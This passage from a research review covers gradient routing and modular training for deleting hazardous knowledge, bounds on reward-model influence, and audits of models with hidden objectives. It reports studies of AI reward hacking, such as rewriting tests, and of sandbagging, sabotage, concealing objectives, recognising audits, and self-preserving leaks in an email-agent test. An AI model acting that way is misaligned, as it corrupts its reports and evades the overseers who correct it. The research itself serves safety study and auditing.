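For an example with loss *L* and label *m* (1 for the target topic, 0 for everything else), the updates are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{general}} = -\eta\,(1-m)\,\nabla L, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{module}} = -\eta\,\nabla L$$

where *η* is the learning rate. The general weights still help to predict target examples, so the module can rely on them for grammar and only has to learn what they lack. Later versions also switch the module off for some or all of the general examples, which stops the rest of the network from depending on it.

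Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, using 20 words and word pieces related to virology as the target. Deleting the module raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two biology papers to see how easily the knowledge came back. At its best point, the model's perplexity was still about 20 per cent higher than before the deletion on biology and 3 per cent higher on web text. The increase on biology was almost as large when they left out the 20 target words, so the module had learned more than those words.

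### Absorption

Filtering out documents about virology would work if all of them were labeled, but real labels are incomplete, and the whole model learns from each document the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with deleting a routed module in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data, and hid some of the labels. When labels were missing, deleting the module removed more of this ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

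They attribute this to absorption. Labelled examples first teach the module features that help to predict the target topic. These features also become active on unlabelled examples of the same topic, so the model already predicts those examples fairly well, leaving little error for the general weights to learn from. Absorption requires the module to run on unlabelled text too. In an older modular design, where the target module and the general module never ran together, unlabelled stories taught only the general module, and the effect disappeared.

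In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much target information leaks into the general weights. Their method, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to those weights directly, whereas the original blocked gradients at the activations and let some target information through. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, with a small module for Spanish in each layer. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

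Their gradient measurements support part of the explanation. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the module than English text did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the general weights, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

### The price of removal

Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles, and with another trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The masked model was worse at biology than either, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered model. It needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

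The researchers retrained the models on biology to see how much knowledge of it remained. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed about 92 million biology tokens to match a model trained on everything. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. However, some of the masked model's resistance to relearning came from being slightly weaker in general. By the end, it recovered at a similar rate to a less strictly filtered model of equal general ability.

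Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models with several removable modules, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, one for each topic. They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary training run that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.77 means that the model predicts a topic as well as the unfiltered one did 77 per cent of the way through training. These are the ratios for a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, where low numbers are better in the last two columns:

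| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routed modules | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models that had never seen the topic did just as well, because they had learned most of what they needed from the other stories. A ratio of 0.77 therefore doesn't mean that removing the topic failed.

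The developer can choose how often target text also updates the general weights. Less frequent updates remove the unwanted topics more fully but reduce performance on everything else. When target text never updated the general weights, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics, 0.90 for general stories and 0.88 for kept topics. When it always updated them, those ratios rose to 0.89, 0.97 and 1.04. Training on one topic improves performance on others when they share weights, and isolating the topics loses some of that benefit.

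In a more realistic test, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run closely matched five separately filtered models. For virology, the modules gave results similar to filtering at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the model with its module removed fell further behind the unfiltered model as size increased. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed topics. All these results measure next-word prediction, not performance on tasks.

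Adapters trained afterwards on a filtered model did about as well as the routed modules when the labels were complete. But with half the labels hidden, at 400 million parameters, the ratio for removed topics was 0.60 with routed modules, compared with 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. General performance was slightly lower with routed modules, at 0.96 against 0.99.

The modules also did not interfere with each other, so four of them give 16 possible combinations of knowledge. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's short account of this work, adds that the company has not used the method in its production models. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

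### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All these models had their modules from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of three already pretrained models. The models were mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel components called experts. In each layer, the researchers copied the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. They then continued training so that hazardous text updated only the copies and ordinary text updated only the originals, and trained the router to send each kind of text to the matching group.

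They finally deleted the copies and applied a light round of unlearning, which scrambles the network's internal response to hazardous text. The test was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. These are the results for biology, in per cent:

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
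| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Unlearning only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |

Deleting the new experts without the unlearning step left between 65 and 84 per cent of the original score above chance. When the researchers reattached the new experts to Qwen3.5 after unlearning, its score rose from 32.4 to 80.8. The new experts therefore held enough biology to answer most of the questions, but so did the rest of the network before unlearning. The method had copied much of the knowledge into removable experts without removing it from the rest of the network.

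The full procedure lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by between 4.0 and 5.6 points, with most of the loss in biology and health subjects. Removing cybersecurity lowered MMLU scores less, but Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent. Further training brought it back to 69.9. Similarly, mathematics scores fell when Armstrong and colleagues switched off code neurons.

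Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out. The biology scores came back to very different degrees:

| Model after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning only | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and unlearning, experts absent during fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deletion and unlearning, experts attached during fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

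The last row is the paper's recommended method. The developer reattaches the hazardous experts, fine-tunes the complete model so that those experts take up most of the hazardous updates, and deletes them before release. This helps a developer who finishes all the fine-tuning before deleting the experts. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them, so further fine-tuning would be more like the middle row, where about half or more of the original score above chance returned.

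### Routing a habit of cheating

A few experiments have routed behaviour or goals instead of knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The researchers attached two adapters to a frozen generator, and an automatic monitor checked the model's attempts at each task for cheating. Flagged attempts updated only the adapter the researchers planned to delete, while the other attempts updated both. Flagging did not change the reward, so the model gained nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor.

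In one task, Qwen3-8B had to combine numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor caught only tests that accepted everything, and missed subtler changes such as removing the rule that each number must appear once. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped writing tests that accepted everything but removed that rule in about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts with the adapter in place, but in only 1.6 per cent after the adapter was deleted, compared with 4.7 per cent before this training. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model without the adapter had a success rate about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

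This is encouraging, but it doesn't test absorption. The subtler tricks never became common during training, probably because the obvious one already earned full reward. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak overall.

They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which involved cheating, with labels on only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions both cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Each method was trained only once, and the advantage was unclear without the prompt. The result also suggests that the separation was incomplete. The generator was frozen and the cheating adapter had been removed, so the remaining adapter must have made the model less likely to cheat than the untrained model.

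The deleted adapter may have held an inclination to cheat, some cheating techniques, or both. Given programming problems in a similar format, the complete Qwen3-8B system often wrote the expected answers directly into its code, a trick it could not have practised in training. This suggests a broader inclination to cheat. In four of five variants with less familiar formats, however, it cheated about as often as the original model, so the inclination didn't extend very far.

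Cloud and colleagues had earlier routed two goals to separate experts in one agent, which could walk to a diamond or a ghost in a toy five-by-five grid world. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert. After training, they could turn off the ghost expert to get an agent that sought diamonds. With labels for 5 per cent of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

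However, each expert received the whole map, and the two shared only a simple final layer, so each had to learn to navigate on its own. The experiment separated the two goals from each other but not from the skill of pursuing them, since switching experts changed both.

### What it would take for preferences

A paper about viruses can have a single label because all of it is about one topic. A preference for politeness affects answers on every subject, and a polite answer also contains facts and reasoning. If a developer sent all polite answers to a module, and these included the only answers about tax law, deleting the module would also delete the model's knowledge of tax law.

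The general weights would therefore need to learn the facts from other examples. They could then predict the facts in a polite answer, leaving the module to learn mainly the politeness. This would be absorption in the other direction, into the general weights. It would probably work best if the model learned most of its facts first, or if the training data included the same facts in several tones. A preference for truth over popular misconceptions would be harder to isolate, because the labelled answers would differ from the others in exactly the facts that the module should not contain.

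Deleting a preference module also has a different effect from deleting a knowledge module. A model without its virology module knows less about viruses, but a model without its politeness module still has to write in some tone. It would fall back on its general weights, which Christian and colleagues found already contain preferences from pretraining. A developer who wanted to swap preferences would need a module for each one, all compatible with the same general weights. Roland and colleagues' modules combined well, but they held knowledge rather than preferences, and the researchers don't know how later preference training would affect the separation.

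Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem assumes that there are no labels, so it does not apply when labels are used. If a label marking gentler texts depended only on preference, a developer who knew this could use it to reject the rotated generator from the knowledge and preference example.

But if gentler texts are also more accurate, the label tracks a mixture of gentleness and accuracy, and routing will put that mixture in the module. A yes-or-no label also supplies only two contexts, too few for the auxiliary-variable theorems to separate two factors. Even if the data met all their conditions, the theorems would guarantee only that a model that fits the data perfectly has recovered the right factors. They don't cover which weights store those factors.

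A developer could test a preference routed to a module by training the model on polite and blunt answers that state the same facts, with only some of the polite answers labeled. After deleting the module, the developer would check whether the model had stopped being polite on subjects where no polite answer was labeled, and whether it still got the facts right on subjects where every polite answer was labeled.

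## What can auditing or constraining the module guarantee about the whole system?

Suppose a developer has confined a preference to one module, either by routing or by attaching a reward model to a frozen generator. Inspecting or limiting the module is useful only if we can then infer something about how the whole system will behave. One guarantee about the whole system holds for any reward model whose scores stay within a fixed range, even if nobody has inspected the model.

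### A limit on what a reward can change

The tilt multiplies the generator's probability for each output by exp(*r*/*β*) and divides by *Z*. If every reward lies between *a* and *a* + *R*, then exp(*r*/*β*) lies between exp(*a*/*β*) and exp((*a* + *R*)/*β*). *Z* is an average of these exponentials, so it lies in the same range, which limits the ratio of the two:

$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}$$

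With *R* = 2 and *β* = 1, the largest possible factor is 7.4. If the generator gives an output a probability of one in a million, the tilted system gives it less than 7.4 in a million, however the reward model scores it. If the generator gives an output a probability of 0.5, the tilted system can't give it less than about 0.07.

The limit also applies to groups of outputs, such as all the answers that explain how to build a weapon. The limit on a group's odds is slightly tighter, because *Z* cancels when we divide the group's probability by the probability of everything else. If a group has a probability of 0.5, its odds can fall only from 1:1 to 1:7.4, so its probability can't go below about 0.12.

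A developer can enforce the range by clipping any score outside it, without understanding why the reward model gives the scores it does. But this limits the good a module can do as well as the harm. Suppose the generator explains how to build a weapon half the time when asked. Reducing that to one time in a million requires *R*/*β* to be about 13.8. A faulty reward model with the same range could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to one half.

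A reranker can suppress outputs more strongly than it can promote them. It can return only answers the generator wrote, so choosing the best of 16 multiplies an output's probability by at most 16. But it can almost eliminate an output that the generator produces half the time, because it would have to return that output only if all 16 answers contained it, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts.

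The guarantee applies to the exact tilt, which RLHF only approximates. The trained model could still drift further on prompts that its training didn't cover, because the proof doesn't rule this out.

### When the score applies to every token

The limit becomes much weaker if the system applies a bounded score at every token and rescales the probabilities each time. Each token's probability can then change by a factor of exp(*R*/*β*), and over *T* tokens these factors multiply:

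$$\left(e^{R/\beta}\right)^{T} = e^{TR/\beta}$$

With *R* = 2 and *β* = 1, the total factor can reach 1.2 million in seven tokens, which could make a one-in-a-million phrase likely. Keeping the total factor at 7.4 for a 100-token answer would require a range of 0.02 at each token.

Exact token-level values avoid this problem because they cancel over a whole answer, leaving only the final reward and a constant. Learned values don't cancel exactly, and values taken from another generator may not cancel even approximately. A developer could still enforce a limit by tracking the running total of the log-ratio between guided and unguided probabilities, and switching the guidance off before the total exceeds a set amount.

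### What the generator brings

Each of these limits measures distance from the generator, so none of them helps if the generator already behaves badly. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from pretraining, and the same pretraining text shapes the generator.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for when some of these leanings become possible. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. The researchers computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. At each point, they had the model continue stories about a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. A second model discarded incoherent or unsuitable continuations before the researchers computed the vector.

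Usable vectors appeared within about 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed sooner, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished model after all its preference training, even though the earliest ones pointed in quite different directions from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3). The main results also held for a second model, Apertus-8B.

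A vector for evil shows that the generator can portray an evil character, not that it tends to. Because the generator has this ability before a developer adds a preference module, a prompt or later training could bring out such a character without changing the module.

The documents a generator was trained on earlier can also affect what it learns from preference training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, a written description of how a developer wants a model to behave. They did this after pretraining and before the usual training on examples of good behaviour. In one test, they trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about different specs. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, as a liking for affordable things, and the other explained them as a liking for American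 things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American opinions on politics.

If this result is general, an auditor who inspected only the preference data would see no difference between two systems with different values. However, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the test on six models and found a less consistent effect. They wanted to know whether the spec changed what a model learned from the cheese conversations, or simply made it more pro-American or more fond of cheap things by itself. To separate the two, they calculated

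$$T(\text{spec, cheese}) - T(\text{no spec, cheese}) - T(\text{spec, no cheese}) + T(\text{no spec, no cheese})$$

where *T* is the strength of the trait after each combination of training. A positive result means that the two stages together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. On Llama, the effect appeared for the American spec but not for the affordability spec. They ran each combination only once.

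A more practical experiment replicated better. Li and colleagues tested whether models acting as a company's email agent would do something harmful, such as leaking information, to avoid being replaced. Having Qwen2.5-32B read a spec about self-preservation and then training it on example conversations reduced the rate from 68 to 5 per cent. Baines and colleagues retrained the model and got 6 per cent. The preference data therefore doesn't determine a system's values on its own, but how much the generator contributes varies a lot between models and tasks.

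### Values in the choice of options

A generator also determines which options the module gets to compare. The philosopher Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) that a person's values lie partly in how they divide up their options. In one example, Hamza always picks whichever option is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes, and he chooses double because they are slightly better for birds. He knows that a visible coating would help birds much more, but he doesn't divide the windows by whether they have one.

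On the usual view, Hamza fully values birds and has only framed the decision badly. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he kept framing decisions this way, because part of his thinking doesn't reflect a concern for birds. Aronowitz's argument rests on evidence that how people divide up the world depends on language, culture and past commitments as well as current goals. Someone who has given up a religion may still plan lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. These habits affect what the person does, and they carry information about values that we couldn't infer from the person's current rewards.

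The argument is about humans and other agents with limited time and memory. Aronowitz accepts that it fails for an artificial agent whose designer derives the options from the reward, such as a maze-solving robot that represents only what it needs to escape. A generator with a separate reward model differs from that robot because most of the generator's habits come from text that people wrote for other purposes. Still, one could call those habits a kind of ignorance rather than value.

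An audit faces the same difficulty under either description. Suppose Hamza asks an AI system for advice, and the generator suggests windows coated to protect birds in 1 per cent of its answers. A reward model that strongly favours coated windows, with *R*/*β* = 2, can raise this to only about 7 per cent. An auditor who inspected the reward model would find a strong preference for protecting birds, but most of the system's answers would still not suggest the coating.

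### Modules that pass the same tests

An auditor can test a module on only some of its possible inputs, so modules that give the same results in an audit may behave very differently on untested inputs.

If an auditor tries 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no bad behaviour, the true rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.03 per cent, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than 5 per cent. But this bound doesn't cover prompts that the random selection would never include. One of the models in *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), gives enthusiastic feedback to users who seem to work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Tests that never mention Anthropic can't distinguish it from an ordinary model. Clipping the reward helps here because the resulting limit applies to every module in the equivalence class, including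 the bad ones.

Baines and colleagues give an example of a large change that the usual tests miss. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages according to a charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Yet in conversation the two models showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often.

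An auditor who only interviewed the models would therefore have missed the change, while one who gave them conflicting cases would have found it immediately. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

### Three kinds of evidence

Looking inside a module adds evidence, but different methods support different claims. Joshi and colleagues sort these claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observation, intervention and counterfactuals. They illustrate it with refusals:

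| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Certain activations predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses these activations to refuse |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether other mechanisms exist, and whether the effect extends to new attacks |
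| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave in, a certain change would have made it refuse | A claim about that one response | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence for one claim about a module doesn't establish a stronger claim. For example, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector was enough to change Gemma's choices but wasn't necessary for them. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of models. The wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported, though the study was a small pilot and the result depended on how they interpreted words such as "encodes".

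Counterfactual claims are usually the hardest to support, because they require knowing what would have stayed the same. For example, an auditor may ask whether an answer would have been harmful without the preference module. With RLHF, we can't answer this exactly, because the training changed the generator, and the original generator would have written something different. If the system instead uses a reranker and stores the 16 candidate answers, the auditor can score them with a different reward model and see exactly which one the system would have returned. This is an advantage of keeping the module separate, although the result applies only to that prompt and those 16 candidates.

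### Audits of models with hidden objectives

The best way to test an audit is to hide something and see whether auditors find it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic had four human teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, such as giving higher scores to answers with unnecessary decimal places or with film recommendations at the end. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

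Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) later gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and examine its activations. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of single runs, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Access to the activations and the training data was essential, and an outside auditor might have neither. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agent, so the rates could be lower on an unfamiliar one.

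When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recreated the model from Llama 3.3 70B, it readily admitted its objective until they trained it not to. After that, it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective. Two indirect methods, including asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation, also stopped working. Examining the model's internals was more promising, because one sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited many different flaws. However, no auditors tried to use that feature to find the objective.

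*AuditBench* is a broader test, using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have been trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigates a model and submits up to ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Using ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37 per cent of the time. The best tools, which automatically generated many varied prompts and didn't need access to the model's internals, raised this to more than 50 per cent. Tools that examined the activations were less useful overall but sometimes made a large difference. For one group of models that subtly opposed AI regulation, a tool that answers questions about activations raised the success rate from 0 to 88 per cent.

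Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were also much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. A success rate on one kind of hidden preference may therefore be a poor guide to another. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so these rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. All five did about equally well on ability tests, so these alone wouldn't have exposed the saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two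 hours. The agent's own summary and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two but lost them when it combined thousands of conversations. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, so this was an easier test than the hidden-objective exercise.

Auditors may also need to find hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. One team trained five models, two of which performed poorly unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. According to the online summary *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a second team classified only one of the five correctly using the models' outputs and probes designed to detect deception. When allowed to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

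Fine-tuning was much better at restoring hidden abilities than at showing which models had hidden them. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance every time. But the same training also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a system prefers, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know what it can do. The method also requires tasks with known correct answers and access to training, which outside auditors often don't have.

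Models might also recognise an audit and behave better during it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that automated coding audits were easy to tell apart from real use. Giving the auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code raised the average realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The audited models' rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that the less realistic audits had missed much cheating.

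### Why an audit can expire

A module that passed an audit can become unreliable without changing. A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data. If developers train a generator to get high scores from it, the generator learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, which may include answers that nobody tested. This is called reward over-optimisation.

For example, suppose a generator writes three kinds of answer. About 90 per cent are ordinary, with a score of 0 and a true value of 0. Another 10 per cent are good, with a score and a true value of 1. One answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the reward model into giving it a score of 3, although its true value is −1. Lowering *β* in the tilt represents stronger training:

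| Training | Good answers | Trick answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *β* = 1 | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| *β* = 0.5 | 44% | 2.4% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| *β* = 0.25 | 24% | 72% | 2.40 | −0.48 |

At first, the score and the true value rise together. Then the trick comes to dominate the answers, and the score rises quickly while the answers get worse. An auditor who examined 1,000 of the original generator's answers would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing no tricks. That audit would have been badly misleading about the strongly trained generator, even though it was accurate for the original.

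The bounded-reward guarantee explains why weak training is safer. Rewards in this example have a range of 3, so with *β* = 0.25 the tilt can multiply a probability by up to exp(12), or about 163,000. With *β* = 1.5, the largest factor would be 7.4 and tricks would make up less than 0.1 per cent of answers, but the average true value would be much lower than at *β* = 0.5.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues' replication shows that a model can learn to exploit reward-model flaws in general, not just the ones it practised. They used DPO to favour answers that exploited more of the flaws, but left five flaws out of the training, and the model came to exploit those five more often too. The set-up was artificial because the model had already read descriptions of all the flaws and the researchers rewarded it for exploiting flaws. In ordinary training, a model would have to discover them by trial and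 error, and this experiment doesn't show how quickly that would happen.

A developer can reduce the problem by repeating the audit on answers from the newly trained generator and retraining the reward model on them, much as Liu and colleagues retrained their value network on guided answers. Each retraining gives the generator a new reward to exploit, so the next audit has to sample from the generator trained on that reward. Reranking avoids some of this work because the generator never learns from the scores, but large pools of answers are still risky. In the example above, a trick appears in about 0.2 per cent of pools of 16 answers and 63 per cent of pools of 10,000.
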